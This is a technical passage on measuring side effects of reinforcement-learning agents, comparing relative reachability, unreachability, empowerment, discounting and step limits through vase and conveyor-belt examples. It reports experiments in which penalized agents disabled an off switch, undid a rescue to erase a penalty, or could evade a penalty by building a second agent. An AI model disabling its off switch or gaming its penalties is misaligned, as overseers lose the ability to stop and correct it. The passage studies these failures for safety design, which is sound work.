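"Fewer reachable states" can mean several things if an agent loses some states and gains others. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of ways to limit an agent's effects on the world, restate a general form from Krakovna and colleagues that makes the choice explicit. For each state, take the difference d = R(b;s) − R(x;s), apply some function f to it, and add up the results with a weight for each state. With equal weights, three functions correspond to three ways of counting:

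- *Losses only*, f(d) = max(d, 0): each state that became harder to reach counts, and gains count as zero. This is relative reachability.
- *Net change*, f(d) = d: gains cancel losses. Without discounting, in a deterministic model, this is simply how much smaller the reachable set has become.
- *All changes*, f(d) = |d|: a gain counts against the agent as much as a loss of the same size.

Krakovna and colleagues tested versions that count only losses and versions that count all changes. Engineers have also used net counts. Lafleur describes a score for spacecraft designs that adds a point for every better design the owner could switch to within a budget and subtracts a point for every worse one. A design that can become many excellent designs and equally many poor ones may score the same as one that can become only a middling design. Lafleur also objects to treating flexibility as a quantity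 in its own right, since designers want it only for the better performance or lower costs it may bring later.

Often the choice between the three makes no difference. Suppose the model is deterministic, there is no discounting, and the comparison state is s, the state the agent was in just before it took action a and moved to s′. As with the home state, the agent could already reach from s anything it can reach from s′, by first taking action a, so the reachable set can't grow.

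It follows that R(s;y) is at least R(s′;y) for every state y, so the difference d is never negative, and max(d, 0), d and |d| are all equal. All three ways of counting therefore give the number of states reachable from s minus the number reachable from s′, divided by |S|. The argument also holds when the environment changes on its own, for example if a conveyor belt moves at every step, as long as each action has only one possible result.

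In the model, acting never adds reachable states, even when it gives people new options in the everyday sense. Someone who learns to drive can then get to places that were too far to walk, but those places were already reachable in the model, because the person could take driving lessons and then drive there. Lafleur quotes the economist Koopmans, who in 1964 described almost all real choices as ways of "narrowing down the presently existing opportunity", a description that is exactly right in a deterministic model.

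Because the sets are nested, the losses from successive actions also add up. Breaking the first vase causes a loss of 1/2 compared with the state just before it, and breaking the second causes a loss of 1/4 compared with the state just before that. The total is 3/4, the same as the loss found by comparing the end with the start.

The result is weaker when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent can mend the cracked vase with probability 0.7. If the repair succeeds, the reachability of the whole vase rises from 0.7 to 1. For that state, counting only losses gives zero, the net change is a gain of 0.3, and counting all changes gives 0.3. The repair has made an already reachable state easier to reach, without adding a new one. On average, the agent still can't gain. Attempting the repair raises the reachability of the whole vase by 0.3 with probability 0.7 and lowers it by 0.7 with probability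 0.3, so the expected change is zero. But counting only losses gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for that state, so a penalty based on losses alone would count against the agent's attempt, even though the repair is its best chance of getting a whole vase.

### When the comparison state is the result of doing nothing

The proof assumes that the agent has just come from the comparison state. If the comparison state is instead the one that inaction would have produced, the agent may never have been there, and it may be able to reach states that are unreachable from the comparison state.

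Suppose the second vase is on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break unless the agent does something. Inaction then leads to state 3, from which only states 3 and 4 are reachable. Once the belt has stopped, the three ways of counting give these results (a positive net change means fewer reachable states):

| What the agent does | Resulting state | Losses only | Net change | All changes |
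|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the second vase off the belt | 1, both intact | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Saves the second vase but puts the first on the belt | 2, first broken | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Lets the second vase fall and smashes the first | 4, both broken | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Each of the three columns contains a strange result. If all changes count, rescuing a vase gets a higher penalty than wrecking everything, because the rescue takes the agent further from what would have happened anyway. If only net change counts, saving one vase by sacrificing the other gets no penalty. If only losses count, the rescue sensibly gets no penalty, but an agent that sacrifices one vase to save the other gets the same penalty as one that leaves both in pieces.

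Krakovna and colleagues also observed the first of these problems in an experiment that gave agents 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The comparison state was the result of inaction, and there was no discounting. The agent penalized only for losses took the vase off and left it off, but the agent penalized for all changes collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to remove the penalty.

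Penalizing only losses did worse in an environment with an off switch, which would end the run before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With inaction again as the baseline, the agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while the agent penalized for all changes left it alone. An agent that stays on can reach more states than one that has been switched off, and a penalty on losses doesn't penalize that gain. Krakovna and colleagues don't conclude that every change should be penalized, since a penalty on gains also makes it harder for an agent to make improvements.

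Penalizing gains has another problem. Naiff and Goel report an argument that an agent can get around such a penalty by building a second agent to hold the new abilities for it, because the measure covers only what the first agent itself can do. A penalty on losses can't be avoided this way, since building a second agent doesn't restore anything the first has lost.

It is easy to confuse a penalty on losses with a penalty on all changes. In *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, Barnett (2019) correctly gives the formula for relative reachability, with gains set to zero, and explains that an agent shouldn't go where it would be hard to set everything back to normal. Barnett then adds that the agent also shouldn't enter states that would have been hard to reach if it had done nothing. That is true of a penalty on all changes, but relative reachability penalizes the agent only for whatever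 it loses by entering such a state.

### Empowerment and the swapped vase

*Empowerment* is an older measure of how much an agent can influence its future. Krakovna and colleagues define it as the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state. Mutual information is how much a person learns about the future state, in bits, from knowing the actions. In a deterministic model, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in the time allowed.

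With time for two steps, the agent in the vase model has 2 bits of empowerment in state 1, since log₂ 4 = 2. It has 1 bit in state 2 or 3, and none in state 4. Breaking a vase therefore always removes exactly 1 bit. With a hundred vases and enough time to break them all, the agent starts with 100 bits, and breaking the hundredth vase removes as much empowerment as breaking the first. The logarithm removes the halving that made relative reachability so insensitive to later losses.

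Empowerment also accounts for how much control the agent has. Suppose the agent can play a lottery once, with a thousand equally likely outcomes. Playing adds a thousand states to the reachable set but gives the agent only 1 bit of empowerment, because it controls only whether to play. Relative reachability also handles this case reasonably well. Each outcome has a reachability of 0.001, so the penalty for losing the chance to play is about the same as the penalty for losing one state that the agent could reach with certainty.

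An agent that tries to maximize its empowerment would avoid breaking vases. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would also have a reason to interfere with other people. In one of their environments, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes the sushi, so an agent that wants to keep those states reachable has a reason to take the dish away.

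They also found a flaw in penalizing only reductions in empowerment relative to the comparison state. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase in its place. The vase breaks, and the sushi is left uneaten. If the agent had done nothing, the customer would have eaten the sushi and the vase would have stayed intact. The agent has lost the states with an intact vase and gained the states with uneaten sushi. If there are equally many of each, its empowerment is the same as if it had done nothing, so it receives no penalty for breaking the vase.

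This is the second row of the table above with sushi in place of one of the vases. States 2 and 3 each have two reachable states and 1 bit of empowerment, so the net change is zero. Relative reachability compares the sets state by state, so gaining state 2 doesn't offset the loss of state 3. Its value is 1/4, the figure Krakovna and colleagues calculate for these two states.

A measure can use a logarithm without this flaw. It can take the share of the states reachable from the comparison state that the agent can still reach, and count how many times that share has halved. Each broken vase adds 1 to the penalty, whether it is the first or the hundredth. The swap also adds 1, because the agent can still reach only one of states 3 and 4, namely state 4. However, if the agent can no longer reach any state that is reachable from the comparison state, the penalty is infinite and no reward could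 outweigh it.

Whether the swap should be penalized depends on the vases. If they are identical, few owners would care which one survives. The modeller can then use a single state for "one vase intact", which makes the penalty for the swap zero under all three ways of counting. But if the first vase is a museum piece and the second is worth little, it matters a great deal which one the agent puts on the belt. Relative reachability is 1/4 either way, unless the modeller gives the states different weights.

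## When the two definitions agree and when they differ

Unreachability depends on one target, the comparison state, while relative reachability depends on every state in the model. The two measures are still either both zero or both nonzero if they use the same comparison state b and the same version of reachability, and if every state counts equally. For example, an agent that can still get back to b can't have lost some other state. Two bounds on relative reachability show why.

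### The two bounds

The lower bound comes from a single term of the sum. The comparison state is itself one of the states in the model, and an agent at b is already there, so R(b;b) = 1. The term for b is therefore 1 − R(x;b), which is the unreachability. No other term is negative, because gains count as zero. Dividing by the number of states gives

RR(x;b) ≥ (1 − R(x;b)) / |S|

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues make a similar point in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* about a later measure, which rewards an agent for still being able to reach the goals of possible future tasks. The starting state is one of those goals, so the measure penalizes every side effect that a reward for reversibility penalizes.

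The upper bound comes from a detour. An agent at x that wants to reach some state s can go back to b first and then on to s. If it gets back to b with probability 0.9, and gets from b to s with probability 0.8, it reaches s with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In general,

R(x;s) ≥ R(x;b) · R(b;s)

The product is only a lower bound, since a better route may avoid b. The two factors multiply because, in an MDP, what happens after the agent arrives at b doesn't depend on how it got there. The inequality also holds with discounting, because a trip of m steps followed by one of n steps has a discount of gᵐ⁺ⁿ = gᵐ · gⁿ.

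Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NFTR*, prove the discounted version by joining two policies in this way, and use it to choose intermediate goals for an agent that learns from recorded data. They state that the value of the joined policy equals the product. It can be larger, because the agent may reach s on its way to b, but their conclusion still holds.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so −log R behaves like a distance, in that going through b is never shorter than the best route. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Learning Temporal Distances* for a distance based on how much time an agent spends at its target, with later time counting for less. They divide this discounted time by what it would be if the agent had started at the target, and the resulting distance equals −log of discounted reachability. Unlike an ordinary distance, this one can depend on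 direction. For example, a whole vase is one step from being broken, but the distance from broken back to whole is infinite.

The upper bound now takes two lines. Subtracting both sides of the product inequality from R(b;s) gives

R(b;s) − R(x;s) ≤ (1 − R(x;b)) · R(b;s)

The right-hand side is never negative, so the inequality still holds if gains count as zero. Averaging over all states s gives

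RR(x;b) ≤ (1 − R(x;b)) · A(b)

where A(b) is the average reachability of all the states from b. If the agent can return to b with probability 0.98, its chance of reaching any other state is at least 98% of what it would be from b. The earlier result about a reachable home covered only deterministic models and an agent that had set out from there. This one allows for chance and delay, and the agent need never have been at b.

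A similar result holds for rewards. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli state that keeping the initial state reachable limits how much of the best attainable value the agent can lose on the task its designers really wanted. When rewards are never negative, the agent keeps at least a share R(x;b) of that value, because it can take the detour back to b and then act optimally from there. Turner and colleagues add that irreversible dynamics often make it impossible to keep the initial state reachable.

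### Agreement on whether anything was lost

Unreachability and relative reachability are zero in exactly the same cases, with or without discounting. The upper bound makes relative reachability zero whenever unreachability is zero, and the lower bound makes it positive whenever unreachability is positive. A designer who only wants to know whether the agent has lost anything can therefore check one reachability value instead of one for every state.

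Without discounting, both measures are zero when the agent can get back to b with certainty. With discounting, any delay lowers reachability, so both measures are zero only if the agent is at b.

The two-vase model shows how much room the bounds leave. The figures are undiscounted.

| Comparison state | Current state | Unreachability | Lower bound | Relative reachability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
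| 1, both intact | 2, first broken | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, both intact | 4, both broken | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 2, first broken | 4, both broken | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3, second broken | 2, first broken | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3, second broken | 1, both intact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relative reachability equals the lower bound when the comparison state is the only state lost. When there is no way back, it can equal the upper bound only if the agent has lost everything it could have reached from b. That never happens with the vases, because the agent can always smash whatever is left and reach state 4.

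Krakovna and colleagues also work out the first row with discounting and get a relative reachability of (1 + g)/4. The lower bound is still 1/4, and the upper bound becomes (1 + g)²/4. With g = 0.9, relative reachability is 0.475, and the bounds are 0.25 and about 0.90.

The bounds also hold when outcomes are random. For the cracked vase that the agent can mend with probability 0.7, the unreachability of the whole vase is 0.3. If the only states are whole, cracked and broken, the agent can still reach the cracked and broken states with certainty, so relative reachability is 0.3/3 = 0.1, which equals the lower bound.

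The agreement depends on counting only losses. In the earlier conveyor belt example, inaction leads to state 3, and an agent that saves the second vase by sacrificing the first ends up in state 2. It can't reach state 3 from there, so unreachability is 1, but the net change in the number of reachable states is zero. If all changes count, an agent that lifts the second vase off the belt gets a score of 1/2, although it could still reach state 3 by breaking the vase.

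The two measures are zero for the same actions, but relative reachability can be small when unreachability is large. With a hundred vases and an unreachability of 1, relative reachability can be anywhere from about 8 × 10⁻³¹, when the agent breaks the last vase left, to just under 1, when it breaks them all at once. This matters if a designer sets a limit above zero. Relative reachability never exceeds unreachability, because A(b) is at most 1, so an agent that keeps unreachability below 0.01 also keeps relative reachability below 0.01. The reverse isn't true. If the comparison state is the one just before each action, an agent that keeps relative reachability below 0.01 can still break the seventh vase, at a loss of 1/128, and every vase after it.

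### Totals along a path

Suppose the environment is static and deterministic, there is no discounting, and the designer compares each state with the one just before it. Each step then has an unreachability of 0 if the agent can undo it and 1 if it can't, so the total penalty is the number of irreversible steps.

As the previous section showed, the losses in relative reachability add up to the overall loss, so their total depends only on how many states the agent could reach at the beginning and at the end. The total is always below 1, because the agent can reach at least the state it is in.

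| How the agent breaks 100 vases | Total unreachability | Total relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100 | 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Ten at a time, by tipping trays | 10 | 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| All at once, by pulling over the shelf | 1 | 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The damage is the same in all three rows. Total unreachability varies by a factor of 100 depending on how the agent divides up the work, while total relative reachability doesn't change. Naiff and Goel describe another penalty with this property, based on chosen features of the world. At each step, the penalty is the discounted difference from the comparison state after the step, minus the difference before it. The total for the run depends only on the final state and its comparison state.

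When the total penalty depends on the number of steps, it can encourage an agent to do more damage. Suppose that an agent needs ten broken vases for a mosaic, and that β, the size of the penalty, is 2. Under unreachability, the agent's penalty is 20 points if it breaks ten vases one by one, but only 2 if it pulls over a shelf of 100 vases in one step. It therefore saves 18 points by breaking ninety vases that it didn't need to break.

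Relative reachability removes that reward but does little to protect the ninety vases. The penalty is about 1.998 points for ten broken vases and just under 2 for a hundred, so the agent still pulls over the shelf if that saves it a single one-point move. The logarithmic measure from the previous section, which counts how many times the share of reachable states has halved, would give a penalty of 20 points for the ten vases and 200 for the shelf.

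### Groups of mutually reachable states

The two totals differ because one counts the moves the agent can't reverse and the other counts the states those moves make unreachable. Two states are in the same group if the agent can get from each to the other. Every state belongs to exactly one group, and graph theorists call these groups strongly connected components. Moving within a group loses nothing on either measure. Once the agent leaves a group it can never come back, since otherwise the state it moved to would have been in the group.

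In an example building of 100 rooms, the state is the room the agent is in. A one-way door leads from the porch to the hall, and another from the hall to the cellar. The agent can move freely among the hall's rooms and among the cellar's rooms.

| Group | Rooms in the group | Rooms the agent can reach from it |
|---|---|---|
| Porch | 1 | 100 |
| Hall | 89 | 99 |
| Cellar | 10 | 10 |

Going through either door has an unreachability of 1. The relative reachability is 1/100 for leaving the porch and 89/100 for leaving the hall. An agent that goes from the porch to the cellar therefore has a total unreachability of 2 and a total relative reachability of 0.9, however long it moves around the hall.

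Total unreachability is always the number of times the agent crosses from one group to another. For each crossing, relative reachability counts the states in the group the agent has left, plus those in any other group it can no longer reach. In the vase example, no breakage is reversible, so each of the four states is its own group. Breaking the first vase takes the agent out of state 1 and also puts state 3 out of reach, so the agent loses two states rather than one.

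Xie and colleagues use the same grouping when they define a reversible state as one in the same component as the start. However, they require only some chance of getting from each state to the other, so a whole vase and a cracked one would share a group even though the repair fails 30% of the time. The simple totals above hold only in a deterministic model, where the agent either can get back or can't.

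*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* calls an MDP with several such groups *irrecoverable* if the groups differ in the best average reward the agent can earn in the long run. If a cleaning robot can earn as much per step in the cellar as in the hall and the porch, the building is not irrecoverable, even though going down to the cellar cuts off 89 rooms for good.

### How far unreachability ignores magnitude

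Other papers repeat Krakovna and colleagues' criticism that unreachability ignores the size of the damage. The paper on future tasks compares breaking an egg with setting the kitchen on fire, and Naiff and Goel object that unreachability treats all irreversible actions as equal. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) lists the ability to measure the size of different irreversible changes as an advantage of relative reachability.

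For a single step in a deterministic model without discounting, unreachability can only be 0 or 1, so pulling over a shelf of a hundred vases scores the same as breaking one. In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld with the box, both ways of pushing the box are irreversible, so they also score the same.

Whether the total penalty over a whole run reflects the amount of damage depends on the comparison state. If the designer always compares against the starting state, further irreversible actions add no penalty once the agent has lost the way back, as Krakovna observed in *AI Safety* (2018). If the designer compares each state with the one before it, breaking a hundred vases separately brings a hundred times the penalty of breaking one, so the total reflects the amount of damage as long as the agent does it in pieces.

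An experiment in the paper on future tasks shows the effect of a fixed starting state. Krakovna and colleagues changed the puzzle game Sokoban so that the agent has to collect coins with boxes in its way. The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself makes the starting state unreachable. With two coins and two boxes, an agent rewarded for reversibility left both boxes stuck against walls to save time, just like an agent with no such reward. An agent rewarded for keeping future goals reachable went around the boxes and left neither stuck. In a simpler environment, where the agent could reach its goal without any irreversible action, both rewards kept it from breaking a vase.

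In a deterministic environment, the future-task reward with a comparison state creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the experiment is a fair test of the two definitions. But the experiment doesn't show that every version of unreachability would fail. A version that compared each state with the one before it would have added a new penalty each time the agent got a box stuck, and none for walking around.

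### When even the verdicts differ

The two measures can disagree about whether anything was lost if some states count more than others. With a weight wₛ for each state, the bounds become

w_b · (1 − R(x;b)) ≤ weighted loss ≤ (1 − R(x;b)) · Σₛ wₛ R(b;s)

The upper bound still holds for any nonnegative weights. If the agent is certain to be able to return to b, it has lost nothing, however the designer weights the states. The lower bound fails if b has a weight of zero. For example, if only state 4, with both vases broken, has any weight, the agent can break both vases with no weighted loss, although it can't return to state 1. So for a given comparison state, the two definitions can disagree only when the agent has lost the way back but has lost none of the states with positive weight.

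Sampling has the same effect, because every state outside the sample has a weight of zero. Krakovna and colleagues used samples of ten possible goals in their work on future tasks. Breaking the first of a hundred vases removes half of the states, so a sample of ten random states would miss the loss only about 0.1% of the time. Breaking the tenth removes only 1 in 1,024 of all the states, and a sample of ten would miss that loss about 99% of the time. Always including the comparison state b in the sample corrects the yes-or-no verdict, because b then has some weight, but it doesn't improve the estimate of the size of the loss.

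A small sample can work well if different kinds of loss tend to occur together. Turner and colleagues used a single automatically generated reward function and penalized the agent for changing how much of that reward it could obtain. They tested this in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which an agent can damage living patterns. In one task, the agent caused 28% of the side effects of an agent trained without the penalty, but in another it caused about three quarters of them. They suspect that damage which lowers the attainable value of many rewards usually lowers it for any single one, which would explain why one reward function is sometimes enough.

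If the two measures use different comparison states, they can disagree in either direction. Suppose unreachability uses the starting state and relative reachability uses the state before each action. If an agent has broken a vase and then switches on a lamp, unreachability is 1 because the agent cannot restore the vase, and relative reachability is 0 because it can switch the lamp off again. Now suppose unreachability uses the result of inaction and relative reachability uses the starting state. If the agent does nothing while a conveyor belt carries the second vase to its end, unreachability is 0 because the agent is in the state that inaction produces, while relative reachability is 1/2.

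## Delay, probability and cost of the way back

The bounds in the previous section hold with or without discounting, but discounting strongly affects which actions count as losses and how large the losses look. A nearly hopeless situation can count as fully recoverable if the measure ignores delay, and an ordinary walk across the room can count as damage if the measure includes it.

Let N be the number of steps that a policy π takes to get from x to y, with N = ∞ if it never gets there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, an earlier version of their paper on the two vases, define both kinds of reachability from this number:

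undiscounted: R₁(x;y) = max_π P(N < ∞)

discounted: R_g(x;y) = max_π E[g^N], with g between 0 and 1

In the discounted version, a run that reaches y after N steps counts for g^N, so at g = 0.99 an arrival after ten steps counts for about 0.90. A run that never reaches y adds nothing, because g^∞ is 0.

A recursion gives the values for all starting states. R_g(y;y) is 1, and for any other state x

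R_g(x;y) = g · max_a Σ p(x′|x,a) · R_g(x′;y)

The agent takes one step, which multiplies reachability by g, and then continues from the state it reaches. If the agent can mend a cracked vase with probability 0.7, the discounted reachability of the whole vase is 0.7g, or 0.693 at g = 0.99.

Without discounting, the recursion can have more than one solution, and the right value is the smallest one that isn't negative. Suppose both vases are broken and the target is the state with both intact. No action changes the state, so the recursion reads R = g · R. With g = 0.99 the only solution is 0, which is correct. With g = 1 every number is a solution, including 1, which would mean that the agent can certainly unbreak the vases. Taking the smallest non-negative solution gives 0 again. *J-P* (2024) proves a general result of this kind for total expected rewards and obtains reachability as a special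 case. In that case, the agent moves to a new dead-end state after reaching its target so that it can't collect the reward twice.

To find the smallest solution, a program can start with 0 for every state except the target and apply the recursion repeatedly. After K rounds with g = 1, each value is the highest probability of reaching the target within K steps. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls this *bounded* reachability. As K grows, the values increase towards undiscounted reachability.

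### What counts as a loss

Suppose an agent shuts a safe whose nine-digit code changes at random after every wrong guess. Each guess opens the safe with probability one in a billion, so at one guess per second the average wait is about 32 years. An agent that keeps guessing will still succeed eventually with probability 1, so the undiscounted reachability of the open safe is 1, and shutting it counts as fully reversible.

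If p is the chance of success at each step, the recursion becomes R = g(p + (1 − p)R), which gives

R_g = pg / (1 − g(1 − p))

At g = 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁹ this is about 0.0000001, so discounted reachability treats the safe as lost.

But discounting also lowers the reachability of states that the agent can restore with certainty. The table gives the unreachability, 1 − R, for several ways back.

| Way back | g = 0.9 | g = 0.99 | g = 0.999 | Undiscounted |
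|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, in 1 step | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Certain, in 17 steps | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Certain, in 100 steps | 0.99997 | 0.63 | 0.095 | 0 |
| One-in-a-billion chance per step | just under 1 | 0.9999999 | 0.999999 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 17 steps come from the Sokoban push described earlier. At g = 0.99, that push has an unreachability of 0.16, although nothing is permanently lost. At g = 0.9, a guaranteed return in 100 steps has almost the same unreachability as no return.

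These small penalties can add up to more than the penalty for real damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe a model in which an agent carries a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. The direct route takes one step but breaks the vase, while the detour takes two steps and breaks nothing. The model has four states, and the starting state is used as the comparison state. The relative reachability penalty is then (1 + g + g²)/4 for the direct route and (1 − g²)/4 for each of the detour's two steps.

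At g = 0.99 the totals are about 0.74 for the direct route and 0.01 for the detour, so the penalty works as intended. At g = 0.4 they are 0.39 and 0.42. For any g below about 0.43, the total penalty is higher for going around the vase than for breaking it, and no choice of penalty size β can correct this.

Leaving out delay has its own drawback, which showed up in the environment where a dish of sushi travels towards a customer. The penalty there was undiscounted relative reachability, and the comparison state was the result of inaction, in which the customer has eaten the sushi. On a small fraction of runs the agent knocked the dish off the belt by accident and left it there. It could have put the dish back, so the comparison state was still reachable and the penalty was zero. Krakovna and colleagues expected that discounting could prevent this, since the agent would then pay for each step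 by which it put off the repair. (In another gridworld, the same incentive can lead an agent to undo its own work.)

### One number for delay and risk

*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) interprets a discount factor g as a random deadline. At every step, the deadline arrives with probability 1 − g, whatever the agent does, so the chance that it hasn't arrived after N steps is g^N. Discounted reachability is then the highest probability of reaching the target before the deadline. At g = 0.99, the deadline comes after 100 steps on average. Moldovan and Abbeel use the same kind of deadline, since their agent's owner may recall it at any step with a fixed probability.

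If such a deadline exists, combining delay with risk makes sense, because each extra step is one more chance of being too late. Otherwise g trades delay against risk at a rate that perhaps nobody intended. At g = 0.99, a certain return after 69 steps scores 0.4998, almost the same as an even chance of an immediate return. Someone who sees only a reachability of 0.5 can't tell whether the agent needs a minute to restore the vase or has a 50% chance of destroying it.

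Halving the probability of return is equivalent to a delay of about 7 steps at g = 0.9, 69 steps at g = 0.99 and 693 steps at g = 0.999.

This can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose an agent has to move a vase out of its way. If it puts the vase on a wobbly shelf, it can put it back in one step with probability 0.9, but otherwise the vase falls and breaks. If it puts the vase in the attic, it can certainly put it back in 50 steps. The reachability of the original arrangement is 0.9g from the shelf and g⁵⁰ from the attic.

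| Where the vase goes | g = 0.99 | g = 0.997 | g = 0.998 | g = 0.999 | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wobbly shelf | 0.891 | 0.897 | 0.898 | 0.899 | 0.9 |
| Attic | 0.605 | 0.861 | 0.905 | 0.951 | 1 |

The two are equal when g⁴⁹ = 0.9, or g ≈ 0.9979. Below that value the shelf has the lower penalty, despite a one-in-ten risk of losing the vase for good. Agents with g = 0.997 and g = 0.998 would therefore put the vase in different places, though their designers would probably think they had made the same choice.

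### As the discount factor approaches 1

Krakovna and colleagues prove that discounted reachability tends to undiscounted reachability as g goes to 1. For a fixed policy, g^N tends to 1 in runs that reach the target after finitely many steps, and is 0 for every g below 1 in runs that never reach it. The average of g^N over all runs therefore tends to the probability of reaching the target.

The best policy can change with g. If a vase had both a risky one-step route home and a safe 50-step route, the best policy would take the risky route at g = 0.99 and the safe one at 0.999. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by comparing the best policy for each g with the best undiscounted policy, but they assume that R_g has a limit as g approaches 1. The limit does exist, because raising g never lowers g^N, so R_g never falls as g rises, and R_g can't exceed 1.

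A shorter argument proves the result without assuming anything about the limit. Let π* be a policy with the highest probability of ever reaching y. Then, for every g below 1,

E[g^N under π*] ≤ R_g(x;y) ≤ R₁(x;y)

The first inequality holds because R_g uses the best policy for that g, and π* is one of the candidates. The second holds because g^N is at most 1 in runs that arrive and 0 in the others, so no policy's discounted score can exceed its chance of arriving. As g goes to 1, the left-hand side tends to R₁(x;y) by the argument for a fixed policy. The middle term lies between the left-hand side and R₁(x;y), so it has the same limit.

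The theorem doesn't specify how close to 1 a designer should set g, because that depends on how long the way back is. For a return that is certain and takes n steps, g must be within about 0.01/n of 1 to keep the loss from discounting below 0.01. The safe needs a g much closer to 1, since its discounted reachability is only 1/2 when g = 1/(1 + p), which is about a billionth below 1.

With a discount factor in the gap between these two requirements, ordinary delays barely raise unreachability, but a way back that exists only in theory still has an unreachability close to 1. For example, at g = 0.9999, a guaranteed return in 100 steps has an unreachability of about 0.01, and the safe has one of 0.99999. Such a discount factor works if the designer knows roughly how long the acceptable ways back take and no important case, such as a repair that takes 10,000 steps, falls in between.

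### Many vases with discounting

In the vase model, discounting shrinks relative reachability as the number of vases grows. Suppose k of n vases are broken, and the comparison state has all n intact. Reaching a target state with m broken vases takes m steps from the comparison state, so its reachability from there is g^m. If the target requires one of the k broken vases to be whole, the agent can no longer reach it. If not, the agent is closer to it than it would be in the comparison state, and gains count as zero.

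Adding up g^m over all 2ⁿ targets gives (1 + g)ⁿ. The targets that the agent can still reach account for g^k(1 + g)ⁿ⁻ᵏ of that sum. Subtracting them and dividing by 2ⁿ gives

RR = ((1 + g)/2)ⁿ · (1 − (g/(1 + g))ᵏ)

For two vases with one broken, this expression equals the (1 + g)/4 from the previous section. At g = 1, the general expression becomes 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, as before.

The first factor doesn't depend on how many vases the agent breaks, and it tends to 0 as n grows. The table shows the relative reachability after one vase breaks.

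| Number of vases | g = 0.99 | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.304 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | 0.5 |

In most of the 2ⁿ states, about half of the vases are broken. With a thousand vases, the agent would need about 500 steps to reach a typical state, so that state's discounted reachability is very low even before the agent acts, and losing it adds little to the penalty. To penalize the first breakage as heavily as without discounting, the designer would have to make β about 150 times as large.

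Discounting doesn't help with the later vases either. Each breakage adds slightly less than half as much penalty as the one before it (the ratio is g/(1 + g)), so the penalties fall a little faster than they did without discounting.

The ratio between the penalties for breaking a vase and for making a harmless change, however, does not depend on the number of vases. Suppose the room also has a lamp that the agent can switch on and off in one step. The same method, applied to this larger model, shows that switching on the lamp while every vase is intact has exactly 1 − g times the relative reachability of breaking one vase. At g = 0.99, breaking the vase therefore counts a hundred times as much as switching on the lamp. A designer who increases β to make up for the shrinking first factor increases both penalties in the same proportion.

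### A limit on the number of steps

Instead of discounting, a designer can ask whether the agent can get back within a fixed number of steps. Grinsztajn and colleagues define the *degree of reversibility within K steps*, φ_K(s,a), as the highest probability that the agent returns to s within K steps, starting with action a. The action itself counts as one of the steps. The Sokoban push has a φ_K of 0 for every K up to 17, while a step that the player can undo in one move has a φ_K of 1 from K = 2 onwards.

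A step limit is easier to explain than a discount factor, and it separates delay from risk. With a limit of 50 steps, the reachability of the original arrangement is 0.9 from the wobbly shelf and 1 from the attic, so these values measure only risk. A limit of 1,000 steps also makes reachability close to zero when the way back requires opening the safe, because the agent has only about a one-in-a-million chance of opening it in that many steps.

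The drawback is an abrupt cut-off. If the limit is 49 steps instead of 50, reachability from the attic drops from 1 to 0. The best policy also depends on how many steps are left. An agent with a risky one-step route and a safe 50-step route should take the safe one with 50 steps left and the risky one with only ten.

A long limit is not equivalent to a discount factor close to 1. In *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019) give an example with two ways of reaching a target, both certain to succeed eventually. With their suggested probabilities, the steady option succeeds with probability 0.11 at every step, while the quick-start option succeeds with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.1 at each later one.

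| Measure | Steady option | Quick-start option |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted reachability | 1 | 1 |
| Expected number of steps | 9.1 | 6 |
| Discounted reachability, g = 0.99 | 0.916 | 0.945 |
| Probability of success within 10 steps | 0.688 | 0.806 |
| Probability of failure after 100 steps | 0.0000087 | 0.0000148 |

The quick-start option has the shorter expected time and, for every g close enough to 1, the higher discounted reachability. But the steady option is more likely to succeed within any limit of 53 steps or more, because its chance of success at each later step is slightly higher. Raising g towards 1 therefore doesn't always give the same ranking as a long step limit, though the difference matters little here because both options fail only about 0.2% of the time at 53 steps.

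The two measures are related through the random deadline. For a fixed policy, discounted reachability is a weighted average of the probabilities of arriving within K steps, for K = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with weights (1 − g)g^K. Short deadlines have the largest weights, which is why the quick start has such a large effect.

With a step limit, the two definitions of irreversibility can also disagree. The proof in the previous section used a detour through the comparison state b. If each trip may take up to 50 steps, the detour may take 100. Suppose the agent is 30 steps from b, and a state s is 30 steps from b in the opposite direction. With a limit of 50, the agent can return to b, so unreachability is 0. It could have reached s from b, but s is now 60 steps away, so relative reachability is above 0. The same happens with a limit on cost. The lower bound still holds because b can be reached from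 itself in zero steps, so relative reachability still detects every loss that unreachability detects.

### Three ways to define a return

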